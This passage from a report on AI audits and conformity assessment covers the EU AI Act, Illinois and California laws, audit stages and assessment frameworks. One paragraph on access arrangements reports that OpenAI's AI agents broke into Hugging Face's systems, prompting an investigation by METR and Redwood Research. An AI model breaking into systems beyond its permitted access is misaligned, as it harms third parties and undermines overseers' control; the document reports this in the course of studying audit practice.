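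The provider of a biometric system may assess itself only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or, where the Commission has issued them, substitute specifications. Otherwise, it must hire an outside assessor, called a notified body. Harmonised standards are technical specifications that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, and the Act presumes that a system that follows them complies with the matching requirements. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had by then published only one standard, on quality management. If the delay lasts, more providers of biometric systems will have to hire a notified body. When the police or immigration authorities are to use the system, a public market surveillance authority acts as the notified body.

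Providers of regulated products follow the procedure in the relevant product law. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July 2026 and clarified two points about this. First, putting a high-risk AI component into a product does not by itself oblige the manufacturer to hire a notified body. If the product law lets manufacturers assess themselves when they follow harmonised standards, they can still do so. Second, the procedure in the product law prevails when a system falls under both annexes.

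The hospital's triage assistant falls under both Annex III, which lists emergency patient triage, and EU medical device law, which generally requires a notified body to assess software that informs treatment decisions. Its provider therefore needs an outside assessor. If only Annex III applied, the provider could assess the assistant itself.

A notified body that assesses a biometric system under the AI Act examines the provider's quality management and technical documentation. It may see the training and test data, and it may run its own tests if the provider's are unconvincing. It may examine the trained model, including its parameters, only on a reasoned request and after other reasonable means have failed. The Act does not require anyone to publish the report. If the body refuses a certificate, the provider cannot lawfully sell the system.

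A certificate lasts at most four years for an Annex III system and five for a product. The system needs a new assessment sooner if it undergoes a "substantial modification", which the Act defines as a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. The triage assistant's May update, which reduced false alarms and may have made it miss sepsis, could well qualify. But the provider judges first whether a change is substantial, and it has a commercial reason to decide that it is not.

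The Omnibus postponed all of this. The rules for Annex III systems now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for products from 2 August 2028. The European Union attributes the delay to late standards and the slow creation of national authorities. It also lets a provider that lawfully sold one unit of a given type and model before the relevant date keep selling identical units without a new certificate until it significantly changes the design. A hospital buying a triage assistant in 2029 might therefore receive one that nobody has assessed under the AI Act.

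Notified bodies must also be designated, and each designation covers only certain types of system. The Omnibus adds a list of codes that define these types by product law, biometric use and underlying technology. To avoid a shortage of notified bodies, it also lets those already designated under product laws assess high-risk AI in those products, under certain conditions, for 18 months from 27 July 2026. That period ends in late January 2028, about six months before the rules for products apply, so it will mostly help providers who want certificates early, unless the bodies have obtained designation under the AI Act itself by then.

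### What European authorities may demand

Under the AI Act, market surveillance authorities still supervise providers that assess their own high-risk systems. They can require documentation and full access to the training and testing data. They can also demand the source code if they need it to judge compliance and tests based on the data and documents have proved insufficient. When they find a breach, they can order the provider to correct the system, withdraw it from sale or recall it. For a large company, fines for breaching most of the duties on high-risk systems can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The same ceiling applies to notified bodies that breach their own main duties. These fines do not depend on an injured person bringing a claim.

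Authorities that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can also obtain a provider's documentation. Since the Omnibus, they request it through the market surveillance authority, which must respond without undue delay. These authorities keep any direct powers other laws give them.

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, has exclusive responsibility, with some exceptions, for supervising AI systems built on a general-purpose model when the same corporate group develops both the model and the system. National authorities can ask it to act against such a system, and it must tell them within four months whether it will. It can request information, inspect premises, accept binding commitments and impose fines. The Commission is also responsible for any third-party conformity assessment these systems need.

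The Commission would then judge the evidence before sale and supervise the system afterwards. The advantage is that the assessor would not depend on the developer for its next contract. But an official who later found a serious fault might have to admit that colleagues had missed it.

### General-purpose models

The AI Act treats general-purpose models separately from the products built on them. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a tenth of the threshold in Illinois. The provider must evaluate such a model, including by adversarial testing, and must assess and reduce its risks, but the Act does not require an outside evaluator.

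A voluntary code of practice partly fills the gap. Developers who sign its chapter on safety and security agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models for systemic risks, in addition to their own tests. They may skip the independent tests if the model is about as safe as one already assessed, or if they have searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. The second exception allows for a possible shortage of evaluators, but it may also let a developer set demanding conditions and then report that nobody met them. The European Parliamentary Research Service notes that the Commission presents the code as a practical tool comparable to harmonised standards. However, only harmonised standards create a presumption of compliance, and by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any for these models.

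Article 92 also lets the Commission evaluate a model itself when the provider's information is not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risks, especially after a warning from its panel of independent scientists. The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the evaluation and demand access to the model through its programming interface, or to its source code. Afterwards it can require the provider to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Since 2 August 2026 it has also been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for refusing access.

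No law sets how often the Commission must examine models. It has strong powers over any model it decides to examine, but a developer could go for years without an outside examination if its paperwork looked complete. The Omnibus's preamble calls for the AI Office to have enough permanent staff with technical expertise, though the EU's budget process will determine how many it gets.

### Regulatory sandboxes

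Providers who are unsure how the rules apply to a new system can ask to test it under an authority's supervision in a regulatory sandbox. Under the amended text in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*, every member state must have at least one sandbox in operation by 2 August 2027, a year later than originally planned. States can share one. The AI Office may also set up a sandbox for the systems it supervises, with priority for smaller companies.

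The provider and the authority first agree on a sandbox plan, which may include tests in real conditions. The plan for the triage assistant might let nurses in one hospital see the assistant's suggestions for three months while a doctor reviews every case. The authority gives guidance, looks for risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and checks whether the provider's precautions work. If it finds a serious risk that nobody can reduce, it can suspend the test or end the provider's participation. Article 58 leaves the detailed rules to the Commission, which must ensure that authorities answer applications within three months and generally admit small companies for free.

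At the end, the authority writes an exit report on the activities, their results and what the participants learned. The provider can use it as evidence in a conformity assessment. Notified bodies and market surveillance authorities must take it "positively into account" and speed up their work to a reasonable extent. The report is not a certificate, and the notified body must still reach its own conclusion.

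The rules on who sees the exit report favour the provider. The Commission and the board of national authorities that advises it can read a report only if the provider agrees, and it can be published only if both the provider and the authority explicitly consent. If the test of the triage assistant went badly, its provider could leave the exit report out of the file it sends to a notified body. The authority that ran the sandbox would still know about the test, and it must publish an annual report, or a summary, covering incidents and lessons. That may help other providers, but a hospital considering the assistant might never learn that the test went badly.

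This secrecy is meant to make providers more willing to bring doubtful systems to the authority, because a poor result will not immediately become public. Article 57 also encourages participation by barring authorities from imposing administrative fines under the Act on participants who keep to the plan and follow the authority's guidance in good faith. Participants remain liable for any damage to other people, so this protection does not create the liability gap that worries Brundage and colleagues.

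The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026) cites a World Bank study of sandboxes in financial technology. The study confirmed that sandboxes can help new companies talk to regulators, but the World Bank also warned that extra paperwork and a lack of resources could outweigh the benefits. Article 57 requires member states to provide "sufficient" resources but sets no minimum number of staff or places.

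### Illinois: a yearly audit of the largest developers

Illinois has made audits compulsory for a much smaller group. Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026, after it passed the state senate 52 to 5 and the house 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), California and New York had already imposed transparency and safety duties on large developers, but Illinois goes significantly further by requiring an annual independent audit.

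The audit applies to a "large frontier developer". To qualify, a developer must have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and other material modifications. It and its affiliates must also have had more than $500 million in combined gross revenue in the previous calendar year. The duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later.

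What the auditor checks depends heavily on the developer, because each large developer must write, publish and follow its own "frontier AI framework". The framework describes how the developer handles ten subjects, including dangerous capabilities, security, internal use of its models and the use of outside assessors. It covers only catastrophic risks, roughly those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. It does not cover bias or privacy. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's section on frameworks, including the duty to follow its own framework.

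Suppose a developer's framework says that it will delay releasing a model if testers without training in biology can complete 60% of certain laboratory tasks with the model's help. An auditor could find that the developer ran the test carelessly, or that it released the model after a score of 70%. But if the score was 55%, the developer complied, even if most biologists would consider 30% alarming. The developer could also raise the limit to 80% before the next audit, as long as it published the change and its reasons within 30 days.

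An audit against a developer's own rules still has value. Before the law, a developer could announce a framework and quietly ignore it, but from 2028 an outside auditor will check whether the developer follows it. Because the framework is public, critics can also argue about whether 60% is the right limit. However, a developer with stricter rules gives its auditor more ways to find it at fault, so the law gives cautious companies some reason to promise less.

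The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices, and must have demonstrated competence, including experience of employing or contracting people with expertise in frontier-model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the audit but may not make the fee depend on the result. No state body approves auditors in advance, so the developer chooses the auditor and is the first to judge its competence. The text leaves unclear whether a firm that advised on the framework can then audit compliance with it, though the report must disclose conflicts of interest.

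Auditors are entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for their work, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. In return, the developer can require them to read documents on its premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. Their report must cover:

- whether the developer has substantially complied, with an explanation of any material deviation;
- a detailed assessment of its internal controls, including which senior staff are responsible;
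- the methods used and the kinds of information examined;
- the people who took part, any conflicts of interest and how the auditor managed them.

The lead auditor signs the report. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The developer can remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security or public safety, but it must generally describe what kind of material it removed and why. If the officials request the report, they are also entitled only to a version with permitted redactions. The law exempts "any unredacted version" in the state's possession from public-records requests, so the drafters seem to have expected the state to hold complete copies at times, but they did not give it a clear power to demand one.

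An unfavorable audit report matters mainly because it is public and gives the attorney general evidence. A developer that fails to obtain an audit, breaks its own framework or makes a materially misleading statement about that framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties, and the law gives injured people no new right to sue. The law does not require the developer to adopt the auditor's recommendations, and it sets no penalty for an auditor who signs a careless report.

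These penalties are small compared with the EU's. For a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue, $3 million is 0.03% of revenue, while the EU's maximum of 3% would be $300 million. The Illinois penalties apply to each violation, so they could add up, but a large developer would probably worry more about what customers and investors read in the report.

### California: rules for auditors, but no duty to hire one

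The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the state's existing law on frontier developers, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and describe how they use third parties to assess risks, but it does not require them to use any. The two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 set rules for who may call themselves an auditor and on what terms, but they do not add that requirement.

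SB 813 sets out how the state will designate independent verification organisations (IVOs). Under the enacted text, as reproduced by the legislation-tracking site GovBuddy, the Government Operations Agency must publish the requirements and criteria for designation by 1 January 2028. Applicants must show their qualifications and name the benchmarks and methods they propose to use. The agency must consider whether they have enough technical staff, how they manage conflicts of interest, and whether they are operationally and managerially independent of the companies they assess. An IVO may charge market rates, but its fee may not depend on the result.

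The agency must also create procedures for suspending or ending a designation. It will consider factors including misleading reports, poor records, impaired independence and lapses in cybersecurity. Each IVO will report annually to the agency and the legislature on its standards, methods and funding. The law does not require publication of an IVO's findings about any particular AI system.

California does not require anyone to engage an IVO to develop or operate AI. If someone sues over harm from a system, the fact that it was audited under a standard identified through the scheme is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A developer can therefore show the audit to a jury, and the injured person can argue that it was shallow or covered an earlier version of the system.

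This incentive is much weaker than the one in the original bill. CalMatters' record of successive versions shows that SB 813 first had the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models and applications. In a lawsuit over personal injury or property damage, the court would have presumed that the developer of a certified system had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. A later version replaced this plan with a state commission. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the commission would have written minimum standards of legal compliance and advanced safety standards for auditors to apply.

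The legislature also dropped the commission. The final law directs the agency to identify existing standards and set criteria for auditors, but it does not set a level of safety that AI systems must reach. It therefore resembles the "regulatory market" of 2020 only in part, because that model relied on a government to set the outcomes. California's law is closer to a state-approved list of experts. Compared with the first version, it leaves injured patients better off but gives developers less reason to pay for an assessment.

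AB 1405 covers a wider group of auditors and is mandatory for them. It requires the same agency to open a public registry by 1 January 2029 (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. The term means an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law. An audit of whether a developer is following its SB 53 framework would probably count, even though SB 53 does not require such an audit.

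To register, auditors pay a fee and supply their contact details, certifications, standards and operating procedures. Registration does not test their competence, and the agency publishes the information with a statement that the state does not endorse them. The rules that registered auditors must then follow matter more. They may not audit their own work, so a consultant who builds a company's risk controls cannot then audit them. They may not assign anyone who, in the past 12 months, worked for the company in a role with material responsibility for the subject of the audit. The people conducting an audit may not seek a job with the company during the audit. An earlier version of the law would also have barred them from accepting one for a year afterwards, but the enacted version does not.

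The auditor's report must state what the auditor did not examine within the agreed scope, and any important gaps in its evidence or access. This is similar to the record of untested groups proposed for the triage assistant. If the audit covered all adult patients and the provider withheld the records of those over 80, the auditor would have to say so. But the duty applies only within the agreed scope. If the provider persuaded the auditor to limit the scope to patients aged 18 to 80, the report could leave out older patients and still comply with the law.

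The auditor gives the report to the company that commissioned it, and the law does not require publication. The auditor must keep the report and its supporting documents for at least ten years. Anyone can report misconduct to the agency, which can investigate, remove an auditor from the registry after a chance to correct the problem, and refer the case to the attorney general. Licensed accountants and their firms count as meeting the rules on independence and reporting if they follow their profession's own standards, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints against them. They have an early advantage in this market because few other auditors have such standards, but those standards contain little on how to test an AI model.

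Illinois requires audits but has nobody to check the auditors in advance. California will check auditors, although it requires no audits, and an Illinois developer could use a California designation as evidence of an auditor's competence. The timing is awkward because California's criteria are not due until 1 January 2028, the day the Illinois duty begins.

### Calls for a national law

MLex (2026) reported in September that Newsom and major AI companies were pressing Congress for national standards, that federal legislation remained stalled, and that other states would probably follow California in 2027. Illinois has prepared for a federal law by letting its emergency management agency designate federal rules that developers may follow instead of the state's, but only if those rules include independent audits at least substantially equivalent to those in the state's rules.

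Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a much stronger scheme in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). It would require frontier developers to carry out risk assessments, submit their models to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their companies. A government could block risky training, and a developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The Illinois audit reviews a year of past compliance, but under Amodei's plan an assessor's finding could stop an activity before it began. Errors by the assessor would therefore be far more serious, whether they blocked something safe or allowed something dangerous.

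David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The phrase describes rules that end up serving the companies they are meant to restrain. The serious argument behind it is that a company with billions in revenue can afford resident evaluators and withstand a two-month wait, while a new rival may not be able to. A revenue threshold like the one in Illinois partly addresses this by exempting companies until they are large. It doesn't help a rival that has just crossed the threshold, and it doesn't address dangerous models from small companies.

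The objection applies to voluntary schemes as well as compulsory testing, since companies can shape both. SB 813's working groups, for example, must include engineers from competing AI companies. Their knowledge is hard to replace, but they will be advising on the criteria for the people who assess their employers. It therefore matters who writes the criteria and who can overrule the developer. A government with power to block training could overrule Anthropic as easily as its rivals.

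### Compulsory audits, voluntary verification or supervised testing

Compulsory audits reach companies that would otherwise avoid them. A developer that suspects its security is poor has the least reason to volunteer because it has the most to lose, as O'Neil found when lawyers turned her firm away. But a legislature can order audits faster than anyone can train auditors or agree on what they should check. If there are too few competent firms, developers will still obtain signed reports, and some will be shallow. Illinois has reduced this risk by covering only a handful of companies and waiting until 2028, but it lets those companies write most of the standard.

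One argument for licensed but voluntary verification is that the methods are immature. Fixing today's tests in law could preserve bad ones, whereas several IVOs could try different approaches and drop those that fail. But a voluntary scheme works only if customers, insurers or courts reward developers for taking part. Suppose ten companies sell hiring tools and two know that theirs are faulty. If verification is cheap and buyers expect it, the other eight will get it, and buyers will ask why those two have not. If it costs more than a small company can afford, several sound tools will also go unverified, and buyers will find it hard to identify the faulty ones. SB 813 does little to lower the cost of verification or increase the reward for it.

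Supervised testing suits providers who do not yet know what the rules require of them. It gives the regulator practical experience and can reveal faults before the public encounters them, earlier than an annual audit or a certificate would. But it takes a lot of officials' time for each product and attracts only providers willing to apply. An authority that has advised a provider for months may also find it hard to be strict about the same system later. To address this, the AI Act leaves the authority's corrective powers intact and requires a normal conformity assessment afterwards.

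The choice therefore depends on how many companies there are and how much harm they could do unchecked. The argument for mandatory outside audits is strongest for frontier developers, because they are few, can afford auditors and could cause harm too great for voluntary participation to be a good safeguard. Makers of ordinary AI products number in the thousands, and auditing them all would exhaust the supply of competent assessors. For them, self-assessment with a real chance of inspection, plus sandboxes for unfamiliar cases, is easier to defend, though less so for tools such as résumé-ranking software, because rejected applicants have little means of noticing its faults.

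| Regime | Who must undergo assessment | Assessor | Criteria | How often | Who sees the report | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, biometric systems and regulated products | Providers | Notified body, or the provider where the law allows | AI Act and any product law | Before sale, after substantial changes and when a certificate expires | Provider; authorities can demand documents | No certificate, so no lawful sale |
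| EU, other Annex III systems | Providers | The provider itself | AI Act | Before sale and after substantial changes | Authorities, on request | Correction, withdrawal or fines |
| EU, models with systemic risk | Providers | The provider; the Commission may also evaluate | AI Act | Continuing; no fixed schedule for the Commission | Commission | Restriction, recall or fines |
| EU, regulatory sandbox | Nobody; providers apply | Competent authority | Agreed plan and AI Act | Once, for a limited time | Provider and authority; others by consent | Precautions, suspension or exit |
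| Illinois, SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Auditor chosen by the developer | The Act and the developer's own framework | Yearly from 2028 | Public and state officials, with redactions | Publicity; penalties of up to $3 million per repeat violation |
| California, SB 813 | Nobody | Designated IVO | The IVO's methods and identified standards | When a developer chooses | No rule on publication | No fixed consequence; the audit may count in a lawsuit |
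| California, AB 1405 | Nobody | Registered auditor | State law | When a client or another law calls for it | The audited company | No penalty under this law for the audited company |

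## The stages of an assessment, from scope to follow-up

Laws on AI audits specify who must hire an assessor in more detail than how the assessor should proceed. Brundage and colleagues propose a standard sequence for audits of frontier developers, adapted from ordinary auditing: scoping, access, evidence gathering, analysis, verification, continuous monitoring and reporting. Much the same sequence suits smaller products, but it should include two more separate steps. The parties should agree on the criteria before the assessor sees any results, and after the report someone should check whether the company has fixed the problems the assessor found.

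The table sets out one workable version of the stages. As in the responsibility matrix for the triage assistant, the lead assessor is accountable for the tests and the conclusions.

| Stage | What goes in | What comes out | Who signs it off | What commonly goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoping | The reason for the assessment; a description of the system | A contract naming the system, its version, the risks covered and the exclusions | Client and lead assessor | The scope leaves out the riskiest use |
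| Criteria | Laws, standards and the developer's own promises | Requirements, with the evidence each one needs | Lead assessor, or the regulator where the law sets them | The criteria are too vague to fail anyone |
| Access | A list of the evidence needed; security rules | Accounts, documents and interview dates | Developer and lead assessor | Delays use up the time for testing |
| Evidence | Access and a test plan | Test results, interview notes and records | Whoever ran each test or interview | The assessor hears only from the people who built the system |
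| Analysis | Evidence and criteria | Draft findings | Lead assessor | An average hides a serious weakness |
| Fact check | Draft findings | Corrections and a record of disputes | Lead assessor | The company bargains over the conclusions |
| Report | Checked findings | A full report and a public version | Lead assessor | Redactions remove what a reader needs |
| Corrective action | Recommendations | A repair plan and the results of a retest | A senior manager for the repairs, the assessor for the retest | Nobody comes back to look |

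### The Carnegie Mellon framework

Kim and colleagues designed their assurance framework to guide an assessor through most of this sequence. They began with five requirements. A framework should:

1. examine both how people built a system and what the system does;
2. cover every stage of its life and everyone involved, including the people it affects;
3. give the assessor clear instructions;
4. lead to concrete recommendations;
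5. come with evidence that people can use it and that it works.

The fifth requirement responds to an earlier review of tools meant to make AI more responsible, conducted by some of the same researchers. The review found that about two-thirds of the tools came without even suggestive evidence that they were usable or effective.

The framework has four instruments. The first is a responsibility matrix, which sets six roles (leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end users and affected communities) against the stages of a system's life, from choosing the problem to monitoring the finished product. An assessor fills it in for each system and uses it to decide whom to question closely on which topics. The second is an interview protocol. For example, it prompts the assessor to ask leaders which alternatives to AI they considered, and to ask deployers how they would know when to withdraw a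 model.

The third instrument, a maturity matrix, describes four grades of practice: Lagging, Basic, Intermediate and Industry-Leading. The assessor grades each topic twice, once for the process the team followed and once for the outcome. The fourth instrument is a report template with places for the scope, the people interviewed, the ratings and the basis for them, and the recommendations.

The researchers tried the framework on two systems, each in an organisation with more than 1,000 employees. One tool tagged business documents for a private firm. The other was meant to improve how a public agency allocates housing assistance, and the agency was still testing it at the time. For the housing tool, the researchers interviewed seven people: three who had each helped to design, develop and deploy it, one leader and three end users. They did not collect the tool's data, performance results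 or documentation, so any example of its performance must be hypothetical.

### Scope, criteria and access

Scoping starts with the reason for bringing in an outsider. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes between confirming a developer's own assessment and testing the system with independent methods. Suppose the housing agency has compared the tool's choices with those of its caseworkers and found the tool better. An assessor hired to confirm this would check the comparison, perhaps by repeating it, while one hired to test the tool independently would choose other past applications and might measure success differently. Confirmation usually costs less, but if the agency chose a poor measure of success, the assessor may end up relying on it too.

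The contract must also define the boundaries of the system being assessed. If it covers only the software that ranks applicants, the assessor could find the ranking accurate and never learn that caseworkers ignore it. Brundage and colleagues warn that a narrow scope can let a company technically keep a commitment while serious risks go unexamined, so they want auditors to be free to adjust the scope during the work. The client will reasonably want a limit on how much this can raise the price.

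The criteria can come from laws, standards, good practice and the developer's own commitments. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that frontier AI has no generally accepted set of criteria with enough detail. For ordinary products, the maturity matrix provides a general set. In its monitoring row, a team is Lagging if it has not thought about how to monitor the system, and Basic if its plan leaves out something critical. An Intermediate plan covers the data, the model's outputs, how people use them and the wider effects. An Industry-Leading team also plans regular interviews with users and affected people.

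A matrix written for any AI system cannot specify how accurate a housing tool must be, or whether the tool should rank a family with children above a sick person living alone. Housing law may settle some of these questions. The agency has to decide the rest, preferably after listening to applicants, and the assessor then turns the decisions into measurable criteria. Brundage and colleagues suggest pre-registration, the scientific practice of writing down questions, measures and conditions for success before seeing any results. If the agency and the assessor do this, neither can later pick the one measure on which the tool looks good.

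Arranging access often takes longer than the parties expect, because housing records contain details of health and family life that the agency may not be free to share. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends agreeing access rights in advance, along with a procedure for requesting more. The procedure is needed because an assessor cannot list every useful document before seeing how the organisation works. The paper describes how METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating why its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The investigators could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data.

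### Gathering evidence

Charnock and colleagues group evidence by whether it comes from the systems, the staff or the documents. They advise using all three sources so that assessors can check each against the others. The Carnegie Mellon framework uses interviews for evidence about process, and data, code, models and documents for evidence about outcomes.

Staff can provide information that is missing from an assessment file. In interviews about the housing tool, one end user told the researchers that they wanted concrete information about the model's later effects but had no way to get it. A file could contain a detailed monitoring plan without showing that the people who use the tool never learn what happens to applicants.

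The interviews also had weaknesses. Three successive teams had worked on the tool, so knowledge of early decisions had been lost. The same end user found it hard to recall work from long before, struggled with some of the questions and doubted whether the answers were helpful. They also thought that people in need of housing might not understand the questions. One of the protocol's questions for affected communities, about their role in assessing the model's impact, would puzzle most housing applicants. Asking what happened after they applied would probably produce better evidence. The researchers interviewed no applicants, so the trial did not meet the framework's requirement to include the people a system affects.

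Charnock and colleagues note that staff may also censor themselves when an outside assessor is on site, or move delicate conversations to channels the assessor cannot see. Private interviews help, as does comparing what managers describe with what users experience.

### From requirement to evidence in a Swiss scheme

Assessors need technical tests, not just interviews, to establish how often a model is wrong, but laws and standards seldom specify which tests to use. In *AI Assessment in Practice*, Forster, Schilling and colleagues describe a certification scheme that they developed with the Swiss certification company CertX to connect laws and standards to technical tests.

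They analysed 38 documents, including EU legislation, international standards and guidance on aviation safety, and drew up a list of objectives. Each objective has "means of compliance", the processes, documents or technical methods an applicant must have in place. The version they describe has 139 objectives and 260 means of compliance. Reliability accounts for 36 objectives and 105 means, human oversight for 62 and 65, and safety for only 2 and 6. To supply the technical methods, the researchers identified 95 ways of testing models and selected 50 for trials.

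One objective asks the applicant to define metrics for the system's performance and reliability, which helps to show that it meets the EU AI Act's requirement on accuracy. It has three means of compliance. They can be followed through one of the scheme's two test cases, a system that classifies skin lesions, with invented figures:

- *Choose suitable metrics for each task.* Overall accuracy would be a poor choice. If 5% of lesions are cancerous, a system that calls every lesion harmless is right 95% of the time. The applicant chooses sensitivity, the share of cancers that the system flags.
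- *State the expected performance on the training, validation and test data.* The applicant expects a sensitivity of at least 95% on the test data.
- *Justify the choice of metrics.* The applicant argues that a missed cancer does more harm than an unnecessary biopsy.

An automated pipeline then runs the system on the test images. The system flags 188 of 200 cancers, a sensitivity of 94%, and the pipeline stores that figure with the model and data versions used. The assessor withholds approval because the sensitivity is below the promised 95%.

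All of this is recorded in Jira, a commercial project-tracking program. Each objective is a parent entry, and its means of compliance are child entries. Each entry shows the stage of the system's life, the risk level, the source documents and whether anyone has approved it. The certifier copies a master project for each new customer and adapts it. Separately, the pipeline monitors the model's code and data, and any change starts a new round of training and testing. A reader can therefore trace a requirement to a test result, and a developer can find out within hours if an improvement has broken something else.

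Even with this detail, the assessor needs judgement, because the three means of compliance require the applicant to define, state and justify. An applicant who promised a sensitivity of 80% and defended it fluently could satisfy all three, unless the assessor knew enough about skin cancer to object.

Forster and colleagues had also not yet added data governance, fairness or privacy to the scheme, and they point out that fairness has no universally accepted metrics. For the housing tool, this would leave out much of what applicants care about. The researchers found human oversight hard to automate and expect large language models to need new requirements and methods. They tried the workflow on the skin-lesion system and on one that detects vehicles on construction sites. They say these trials show that the workflow is effective, but they give no results from either.

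### Turning evidence into a rating

Analysis compares the evidence with the criteria. The Carnegie Mellon template lists 41 topics in five groups of life stages. Each topic gets a grade for process and a grade for outcomes, which makes 82 grades. The rules for combining them work as follows:

- If the assessor could not grade something for lack of access, that stage gets a rating of 1, "inadequate access".
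- Otherwise, a single Lagging grade gives the stage a 2, which means that it falls short of baseline expectations.
- If the lowest grade is Basic, the stage gets a 3.
- If every grade is Intermediate or better, it gets a 4.

The system's overall rating equals its lowest stage rating. Suppose the housing agency's monitoring plan covers data and outputs but not what happens to applicants, and everything else is Intermediate or better. The plan is Basic, so the stage that includes monitoring gets a 3, and so does the whole system. If the agency had no monitoring plan, the overall rating would be 2.

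These rules prevent good work in one area from hiding neglect in another. A system with 81 grades of 4 and one grade of 1 has an average of 3.96, yet its overall rating is 2. But because Kim and colleagues weigh all topics equally, a team with untidy records can get the same rating as one that has no plan for harm and several other failings. Readers therefore need to see the individual grades as well.

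Another problem is that the lowest rating describes how much access the assessor had, while the other three describe the system. A company that expects a 2 could withhold one document and receive a 1, and "inadequate access" may embarrass it less than a finding of poor practice. Under the same rules, both systems in the trials would have received a 1, because the researchers had no evidence about outcomes.

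### Checking the facts with the assessed party

An assessor who has spent a few weeks with a system will get some things wrong, and its developers are well placed to notice. Under Brundage and colleagues' proposal, a company could correct factual errors, supply evidence the auditor has missed, and respond to preliminary conclusions. The auditor would document these responses and include them in the final record where appropriate. Remaining disputes would go to a procedure, such as arbitration, that does not delay the audit for long. Charnock and colleagues add a time limit and want the evaluator to keep editorial control.

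Suppose assessors write in a draft report on the housing tool that the agency, following the tool's rankings, offered homes to 12 of 100 disabled applicants and 80 of 400 others. The offer rates are 12% and 20%, so the rate for disabled applicants is 0.6 times the rate for others. The agency replies that 40 of the disabled applicants had withdrawn before it made any offers. The rate among the remaining 60 is 20%, so the gap seems to have disappeared.

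The correction is legitimate, but the assessor should not accept it yet, because the agency looked for withdrawals only in the group where they helped its case. If the assessor checks the records and finds that 80 of the other 400 applicants had also withdrawn, the rate for that group rises to 80 out of 320, or 25%. The rate for disabled applicants is then 0.8 times the rate for the other group, which is a smaller gap than the draft reported, but the agency's reply was wrong to remove it entirely.

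A request to change "disadvantages disabled applicants" to "offers opportunities for further refinement" brings no new fact, unlike a factual correction. An assessor can separate the two kinds of request by requiring evidence with each one and logging which were accepted and refused. Otherwise, small concessions on wording can change a conclusion without anyone deciding to change it.

Fact-checking can also lead to more investigation. METR and Redwood Research had planned two days on site at OpenAI. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI agreed to two more visits, for a total of six days, so that the investigators could clarify questions and address limitations in earlier versions of their report. The extra visits improved the work, but they depended on the consent of the company under investigation.

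### Reporting and corrective action

Brundage and colleagues want the report to give the scope and any exclusions, the level of assurance, the conclusions with the reasoning behind each, and recommendations. *Audit Cards* (2025), a proposal for reporting the context of AI evaluations, lists six things a report should state and justify: who the auditor is, the scope, the methods, the resources the auditor could access, the integrity of the process, and the review arrangements.

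Different readers need different versions of the report. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full report to the company's board and relevant executives, and sometimes to regulators. The company could publish a summary if the auditor attests that it is fair. Charnock and colleagues would let a developer redact sensitive material, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. The evaluator would state whether the redactions affect the conclusions.

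Current practice gives developers more power than that. In the OpenAI investigation, OpenAI could redact any non-public information except an agreed description of the review's scope and terms. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over what outside evaluators can publish, out of concern for trade secrets. That concern can be genuine, but the developer has a conflict of interest because it decides what counts as a secret and the report may embarrass it.

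After the report, an assessor using the Carnegie Mellon framework bases recommendations on the next grade up in the matrix. The housing agency's monitoring plan was graded Basic, so the assessor would recommend that it also track wider effects, such as whether households still have a home a year later. At the next assessment, the assessor checks whether the agency has done this and, if not, what prevented it. Because the matrix grades outcomes separately, the agency could not earn full credit by adding a paragraph to its plan without collecting data.

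Someone inside the organisation also needs the authority to fix problems. Charnock and colleagues propose that the developer name a senior employee who is accountable for the response, publish which recommendations it will adopt and how, and report its progress. Evaluators could take serious or unresolved concerns to the board and eventually, in the worst cases, to a government body. In METR's three-week pilot at Anthropic in March 2026, the company acted quickly on some serious findings, but METR's public report does not describe any formal process for handling a refusal to act.

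### How much the Carnegie Mellon trials show

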